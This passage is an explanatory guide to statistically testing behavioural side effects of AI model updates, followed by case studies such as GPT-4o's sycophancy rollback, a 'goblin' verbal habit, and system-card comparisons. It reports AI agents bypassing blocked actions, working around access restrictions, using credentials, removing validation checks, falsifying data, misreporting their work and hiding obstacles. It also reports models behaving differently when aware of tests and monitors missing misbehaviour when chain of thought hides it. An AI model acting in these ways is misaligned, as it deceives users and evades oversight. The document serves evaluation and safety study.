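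A score for "witty" is better treated as a prediction about particular readers than as a measurement with one correct value. If half of a product's users find the modified model wittier and half find it less witty, the win rate is 50%, the same as if nobody had noticed a difference. A majority vote on each pair would also hide the split. Testers can recruit raters who resemble the product's users, keep every rater's answer, and report agreement separately for each descriptor.

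### Longer answers

In Cho and colleagues' study, longer replies generally did better on "friendly" and "empathetic", but length was less closely linked to results on some other attributes. Asking for impartial replies gave a win rate of 57.7% on "impartial", although those replies were longer than the neutral ones in only 42.6% of comparisons.

Some of this advantage is real, because a longer reply has more room for sympathy or explanation. The rest may come from verbosity bias, where longer replies score higher for their length alone. The evidence on current judges conflicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found the bias in all five of the 2026 LLM judges it tested, while *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found it strong in cheap ones but absent in the most capable. A tester can check a particular judge for this bias by padding some answers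 with sentences that add nothing and seeing whether their scores rise.

To adjust graded scores for length, the tester first uses the base model's answers to estimate how much an attribute's score rises when an answer doubles in length. Call this b. If the average length goes from L to L′ and the score from s to s′, then

adjusted change = (s′ − s) − b · log₂(L′ / L)

Suppose b is 0.3 for "empathetic" and fine-tuning raises the score from 2.4 to 3.0 while answers grow from 200 to 400 words. Length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.6-point rise, leaving 0.3 that length does not explain. The estimate of b should come from the base model alone, because otherwise part of the effect of fine-tuning could be counted as an effect of length.

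Ong and colleagues made a similar adjustment. They also tried to predict every side effect from how much the steering changed the length of answers and how strongly the measured behaviour's score depended on length. These predictions explained 11%, 17% and 19% of the variation in side effects in the three models, so length alone could not account for most of that variation.

Whether to adjust depends on the question. In the earlier example of an assistant fine-tuned to be concise, the win rate for "expert" fell to 33.5%. Users receive the short answers, so the unadjusted figure describes their experience. The adjusted figure helps the developer find out whether anything besides the shortening made the answers seem less expert.

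### Changes due to chance

That example had 40 descriptors and 200 prompts. To test whether a win rate differs from 50% by more than chance, the tester can set the ties aside and calculate

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

With 120 wins, 80 losses and no ties, the win rate is 60% and z = 40 / √200 = 2.83. If the modification had changed nothing, the probability of a result at least this far from 50% (the p-value) would be about 0.005.

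Sample size also determines how often a test finds a real change. If the true win rate is 60%, a test with 200 prompts and the usual 5% threshold detects the change about 80% of the time. Smaller changes need many more prompts. The last column of this table uses a threshold of 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125, which a change has to meet if it is the only change among 40 descriptors.

| True win rate | Prompts for 80% detection, one descriptor | Prompts for 80% detection, only change among 40 |
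|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,650 |
| 60% | 194 | 410 |
| 65% | 85 | 180 |
| 70% | 47 | 100 |

These figures assume one answer per prompt and no ties. Extra answers to the same prompt add less information than new prompts because they tend to resemble each other. If there are n prompts with m answers each, and the results for answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of comparisons is

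n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With 200 prompts, five answers each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 comparisons are worth about 333.

The stricter threshold is needed because 40 tests at the 5% level produce two false alarms on average even if nothing has changed. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. In practice, false alarms often occur together, since a chance rise in "friendly" will probably come with a rise in "warm".

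The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate. The tester chooses an acceptable rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compares the i-th with the threshold i · q / m. The tester then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold and reports that change and all those earlier in the list. Here are eight invented results with q = 0.05.

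| Rank | Descriptor | p-value | Threshold | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | expert | 0.001 | 0.00625 | yes |
| 2 | patient | 0.005 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 3 | formal | 0.021 | 0.01875 | yes |
| 4 | curious | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 5 | polite | 0.040 | 0.03125 | no |
| 6 | witty | 0.130 | 0.0375 | no |
| 7 | honest | 0.410 | 0.04375 | no |
| 8 | direct | 0.730 | 0.05 | no |

The p-value for "formal" is above its threshold, but the tester still reports "formal" as a change because "curious", the next attribute in the list, meets its own threshold. Without correction, "polite" would also count as a change. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, would keep only "expert" and "patient".

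The list should contain only off-target descriptors. An intended change such as "concise" is almost certain to pass, so it would rank near the top and loosen the threshold for every other descriptor. Ong and colleagues therefore left out each steered behaviour's effect on itself. In the smaller Gemma model, they tested 3,432 possible side effects and reported 1,124. With q = 0.05, about 56 of the reported effects could be false alarms.

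Statistical corrections don't protect against a biased judge. A judge that favours long answers does so on most prompts, so adding prompts only makes the misleading result look more certain.

### When a test finds no change

A large p-value can mean that nothing changed or that the test was too small to detect a change. Equivalence testing separates these cases. The tester decides in advance which changes are too small to matter, for example any win rate between 45% and 55%. The tester then checks whether the true rate is above 45% in one test and below 55% in another, and can conclude that any change is negligible only if both tests succeed. Donald Schuirmann examined this method in 1987 for comparing versions of a drug.

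With two tests at the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. These are three of the descriptors from the example.

| Descriptor | Wins / losses / ties | Win rate | p-value | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 52 / 118 / 30 | 33.5% | below 0.001 | 28.5% to 38.5% | changed |
| direct | 70 / 66 / 64 | 51% | 0.73 | 46.2% to 55.8% | unclear |
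| condescending | 24 / 16 / 160 | 52% | 0.21 | 49.4% to 54.6% | negligible change on these prompts |

The interval for "direct" rules out a large rise, but it is slightly too wide to show that the attribute stayed the same. If there were no ties, the testers would need about 860 prompts to have an 80% chance of confirming that an unchanged attribute lies within the equivalence margin.

"Condescending" passes the equivalence test only because its 160 ties make the interval narrow. On the 30 messages from confused users, its win rate was 80%, with a p-value of about 0.0003. An equivalence test run only on the full set of prompts can therefore be misleading. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction should also include results on the prompts chosen for each descriptor.

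The tester can also compare the base model with itself by generating two separate sets of answers to the same prompts, labeling one set "modified" and running the whole suite. Any differences must come from random sampling or the judge, so they provide a baseline for judging the real results. With 40 descriptors, about two should have p-values below 0.05, although the number can vary more when descriptors are related. If ten do so in run after run, the procedure probably has a fault, such as counting several answers to one prompt as independent.

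Because both sets come from the same model, this comparison can't reveal a judge's preference for longer answers or a halo effect. It also doesn't measure the side effects of the modification procedure itself. A tester can measure those with a control modification, as Ong and colleagues did when they steered in random directions. For fine-tuning, a tester could train a copy of the base model on its own answers, with the same number of examples and the same settings. If that copy also becomes less friendly, the developer has reason to suspect the training procedure as well as the new examples.

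## What do developers do before release, and when a test finds a side effect?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most of its tests. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company changed, how it tested the result and why it released the model anyway.

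### The GPT-4o update

In the year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several weighted reward signals, such as whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

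The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a user presents a poor business plan, and training compares an honest reply with a flattering one. New signals A and B each slightly favour the flattering reply.

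| Reward signals in use | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.50 | honesty |
| Main signal and A | 1.00 | 0.95 | honesty |
| Main signal and B | 1.05 | 0.95 | honesty |
| Main signal, A and B | 1.25 | 1.40 | flattery |

Separate tests of A and B would find no problem, so testers also have to test the combined model. OpenAI did this in four ways.

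| Check | What it covers | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed datasets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but sycophancy was not an explicit finding |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
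| A/B test | A small number of users try the new model, and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test and the new reward signal both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test was not an independent check on the signal. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test that counts approval, even if its answers have become worse. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

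The company therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of some expert testers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

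In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release. In a second post, on May 2, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Later, in the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the model's main advances.

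A sycophancy test would probably have caught this failure. Letting expert testers block a release is a broader safeguard, because they can object to a change that no test covers.

### A verbal habit from one reward signal

OpenAI's next published case was less harmful but better documented. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No benchmark score fell, but after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

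The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Relative to other responses, its rate was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high. The system prompt for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

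To find the rest, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures increased during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt, so it concluded that the habit had transferred to those responses. It also describes a feedback loop in which model-written answers containing the creature words became examples for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and of other animals that seemed to be part of the same habit, such as raccoons and pigeons.

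This is good evidence for the cause because the investigators examined the reward as well as the finished models. But they could do this only because someone had named the words to count. A gradual rise in condescension would have been harder to trace because no short list of words identifies it.

### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

A system card is a report on a model's safety tests that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of alignment tests, which mostly measure whether an agent deceives users or exceeds its permissions. The table gives failure rates, and its first three rows are for the highest reasoning effort.

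| What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing an action that a second model has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in office software, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

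GPT-5.6 Sol also misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely to hide that its search tool was broken. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The company built the first two after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have been trained directly on them.

A few other measurements relate more closely to the model's manner. In long conversations with simulated users, Astra complied more often with OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance and mental health. The company also found it less likely to add unnecessarily judgemental caveats. But the alignment tests don't score warmth, humour or condescension. Anthropic's comparison of Claude models' values and Google DeepMind's diffing agents are better suited to finding changes in these traits.

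OpenAI does adjust some scores for length. Longer answers can satisfy more items in the rubric of HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, so the company subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2, which gives

68.2 − 1.47 · (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score was 60.5, so longer answers don't explain Astra's lead.

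Test results can also depend on the reasoning setting. For an update to GPT-5.6 in August 2026, OpenAI ran the safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for most use. The highest setting is useful for studying agents on difficult tasks, but a change that appears there may not appear in quick everyday answers. To compare successive versions, developers need results at the same setting.

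### Repeating real tasks with both models

To compare the models on ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one. A language model simulated tool responses, so neither model could affect real systems. A monitor, another language model, then classified any misbehaviour into 11 categories and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

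OpenAI reports 34 flags at level 3 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each flag comes from a different task, the formula for paired comparisons gives

z = (73 − 34) / √(73 + 34) ≈ 3.8

which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Milder flags, at levels 1 and 2, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. But flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, so the overall improvement hid a change for the worse in one category.

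The monitor relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they act. According to the same system card, Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. The number of flags may therefore have dropped partly because the monitor now misses some misbehaviour. This is more of a concern for deception or concealed uncertainty than for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI expects a monitor to detect from the actions alone.

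Models may also behave differently if they realise they are in a test. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When the researchers left out every task where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. Leaving out these tasks reduces the concern, but it can't account for awareness that a model doesn't write down.

Tests can also overstate how often a model will fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so for that behaviour at least, the tests were more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they would fail.

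### Automated audits

Replaying old tasks finds only the failures that those tasks allow. OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which are language models that can change a task or its surroundings, observe how the model being tested responds, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. If a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and writes a new test that it can run on several models. An open-ended discovery is turned into a descriptor in the same way.

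The auditing agents look beyond the existing tests, but they are still looking for misalignment, so they have little reason to report that a model has become pompous or dull.

The UK AI Security Institute used an internal version of Petri, an auditing tool, to test Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, with other language models simulating every tool response. In these challenges, the model's earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI's summary reports malicious actions in 60 of 499 samples, including attempts to insert harmful code into open-source projects outside the challenge. Astra had never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's own test, so a zero in one scenario is weak evidence about a similar scenario with a different temptation. The summary gives no corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, so the audit can't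 show whether Astra was better or worse.

Another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, did make that comparison in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence of alignment, because it had only three days for testing and the model often identified the situation as a test.

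### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

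The model was also better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to the Journal's text, published in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It was less "lazy", the company's term for giving up too easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and continuing when it becomes difficult. This suggests that going beyond the scope is a side effect of training for persistence, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the two.

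With GPT-4o, OpenAI had let good results outweigh a warning, but this time it held the model back. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had done so to meet its safety standards and said that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI would keep the underlying model for more reinforcement learning.

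### Options after a finding

Restoring the previous version is the most dependable repair because the old weights bring back the old behaviour, but it also removes whatever the update improved. When OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update, it reported that users again had a more balanced model, but it gave no sycophancy scores from before and after the change.

Retraining can keep the improvements, though the public evidence that it works is weaker. To stop its models mentioning goblins, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the mentions and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions had already fallen after it retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that personality had produced two-thirds of them, so the fall doesn't show that they became less common elsewhere. GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4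 did, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's account includes no results from a model trained after the repair.

Developers can also retrain a model on counterexamples. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many of Astra's training tasks, and the model then left the planted target alone in a test that had no matching training environment. This is encouraging evidence that the training carried over, but OpenAI also changed other parts of training, including the pre-training data, so the result can't be credited to the penalties alone. Anthropic's experience with ethical dilemmas also suggests caution, because the better test scores didn't carry over to separate audits.

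Rewording the prompt is the fastest repair, and published tests have measured some of its effects. OpenAI tested its models in office software with and without a policy that told them when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which had less room to improve. In the UK institute's simulations, a more explicit ban on internet access reduced Astra's malicious behaviour from 60 of 499 samples to 2 of 500.

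These prompts dealt with permissions, which are easier to state than a change of character. Asking for a lost trait can also cancel the style the developer wanted, as happened in the experiments with style words. A prompt affects only the products that include it. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, then published a command that removes the instruction for users who like goblins.

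A developer can also release the model and disclose the problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a section called "Blocker Deception". Disclosure doesn't change the model, so it helps only people who learn of the problem and can check the model's reports. Resistance to attempts to bypass the safety training also fell, and OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests, which thezvi describes as a partial repair.

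### What outsiders can't check

GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 both became worse at reporting their work honestly, but only GPT-6.1 was held back. That may be reasonable if GPT-6.1's failures were more frequent or more serious. Outsiders can't tell, because the Journal's report gave neither the scores nor the threshold for release. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the report also didn't name the two evaluations.

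The accounts of GPT-4o have similar gaps. They leave out the weights of the reward signals, the results of the A/B test and the number of experts who had doubts, so another developer can't work out how much doubt should have stopped the release. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison on 54,218 tasks, because the tasks come from its employees' work. OpenAI gives examples of what the auditor agents found, but not the number of searches or the share of findings that were false. It plans to publish more results.

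Developers also have no common rule for what to disclose. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a framework that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. Researchers report incidents to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI said the industry had no explicit standard for such disclosures. The framework covers incidents in which a model misbehaves, so a slow loss of warmth between two versions probably wouldn't count. If developers published a list of every attribute they compared, including those that didn't change, users could at least distinguish a trait that stayed the same from one that nobody measured.
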